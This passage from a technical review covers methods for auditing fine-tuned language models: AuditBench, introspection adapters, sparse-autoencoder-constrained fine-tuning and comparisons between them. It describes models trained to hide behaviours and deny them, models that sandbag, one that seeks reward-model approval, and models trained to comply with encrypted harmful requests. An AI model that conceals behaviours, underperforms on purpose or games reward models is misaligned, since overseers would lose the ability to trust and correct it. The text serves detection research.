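The main test was *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An agent investigates each model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads activations. These scores are more informative than a test of the tool alone, since *AuditBench* found that tools that do well on their own often fail to help the agent. However, a method's false reports have little effect on its score, because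 nine of the ten guesses can be wrong.

False reports are the main weakness of this approach. To reduce them, Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training with DPO. They had the adapter describe models it hadn't been trained on, and a judge scored each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and to prefer the true description over descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Accuracy improved, but they still report a high rate of false positives. On a model with no specially trained behaviour, the adapter tends to report one from its own training set.

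Their results on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, show how much this matters. With the adapter attached, two models that really did sandbag reported it in 33.0% of their responses, while models with other hidden behaviours reported it in 15.8%. Suppose one model in ten sandbags. The chance that a single report of sandbagging is true would then be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19.$$

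An auditor should therefore ask many times and compare the rate with that of models known not to have the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a related control for ordinary self-reports. It also asks the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and credits it with self-knowledge only to the extent that its answers about itself are more accurate than those generic answers.

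A correct report can still be incomplete. The model with 52 false beliefs reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. Diff Mining found a similar number but only named their subjects, while the reports produced with the adapter described the beliefs themselves. Even with the adapter, though, the model never stated its underlying aim of scoring well with reward models. In another test, models trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests often reported that they no longer refused, without mentioning the encryption.

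The reports also don't show where the change is stored. On Qwen3 14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without any adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible and only needed to be elicited. This seems plausible, but a vector that makes a model describe its behaviour may be unrelated to how the model produces that behaviour.

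### Fine-tuning through the dictionary

Instead of interpreting a change after the fact, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, allowed training to change a model only through its dictionary features. They froze an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and a sparse autoencoder for one of its layers, and trained a small network that decides, at each token, which features to strengthen or weaken. Its weights $W$ and constants $c$ give every feature a score, $u = Wh + c$. If the score for feature $i$ is further from zero than a learned threshold $\tau_i$, the feature changes by the excess:

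$$v_i = \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\max(0, |u_i| - \tau_i), \qquad h' = h + \sum_i v_i d_i.$$

The autoencoder's reconstruction error stays the same at that layer, so all the change there is in labelled features. A penalty on $\sum_i |v_i|$ reduces the number of changed features to about 95 per token in the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

Each training example paired a preferred response with a rejected one, and the loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to identify, from feature descriptions, "style" features (such as punctuation and lists) and "alignment" features (such as honesty and safety). They then switched off the learned changes to each kind and measured the loss.

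| Preference loss (lower is better) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| After training | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without the changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without the changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

By this test, changes to style features account for 58% of the smaller model's improvement, and changes to alignment features account for 1%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards good presentation as a proxy for quality. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, where the figures are 21% and 6%. More than half of its improvement remains when both kinds of change are switched off, so much of it must come from features in neither category. In both models, switching off both kinds together removes more of the improvement than the sum of the two separate effects, which suggests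 that they partly substitute for each other.

Retraining makes the substitution clearer. When Ferrao and colleagues prevented the larger model from changing any style features during training, its loss still fell to 2.62, nearly as low as before, whereas removing the style changes after training had raised it to 3.21. As in BLOCK-EM, a finished model can depend on certain features even though training could have succeeded without them.

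The method explains its own change unusually completely, but ordinary fine-tuning may change the model differently. With the adapter, the larger model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 76% to zero, whereas a fully fine-tuned version scored 78%. The adapter also reduced the larger model's win rate in a comparison of written answers from 35% to 0.2%. It evidently lowered the preference loss in a different way from full fine-tuning. The results are therefore better evidence of what the preference data reward than of where a normally trained model stores the change. The method also can't identify concepts missing from its fixed dictionary.

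### The same methods on a widely spread change

The earlier example of a hundred features helps compare these approaches. In one version, fine-tuning adds every feature at strength 0.1 on every token, which amounts to adding a single vector $u$. In the other, each feature is active at strength 1 on its own 1% of tokens and promotes a different word.

| Method | Same vector on every token | Each feature on its own tokens |
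|---|---|---|
| Co-activation components | Probably finds nothing | Finds up to a hundred separate features |
| Activation Difference Lens | Finds the whole change | Finds an average that carries about 1% of the effect |
| Introspection adapter | May describe the behaviour | May describe some of the behaviours |
| Training through features | May find one feature | Finds about a hundred features |

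Co-activation misses the constant vector because a feature at strength 0.1 is unlikely to be among the five most active on any token. Keeping every feature wouldn't help, since a constant strength doesn't correlate with anything. The Activation Difference Lens recovers the vector exactly, but the result wouldn't show that a hundred dictionary features contributed to it.

When each feature has its own tokens, the average difference is only a tenth as long as the difference on any one token. Diff Mining should do better here. With the recommended 1,000 passages of 30 tokens, each promoted word would appear in about 300 of the lists, compared with about 23 by chance for a token from a vocabulary of 128,000.

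Training through features can make a spread-out change look concentrated. In the constant-vector example, one unit of any feature raises the output by 0.2, so an increase of 2.0 requires a total strength of 10. The penalty is the same whether training adds 0.1 of a hundred features or 10 of one. If one feature has even a slightly larger effect than the rest, using it alone gives the lowest penalty, and the result would look like a single readable feature even if ordinary fine-tuning had used all hundred.

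An introspection adapter is the method least sensitive to how the change is stored, so it is useful for finding which behaviours to measure. Once a behaviour appears in the model's report, researchers can plot one recovery curve for the behaviour and another for the report. If the report still describes a behaviour the model no longer has, the two depend on different parts of the change.
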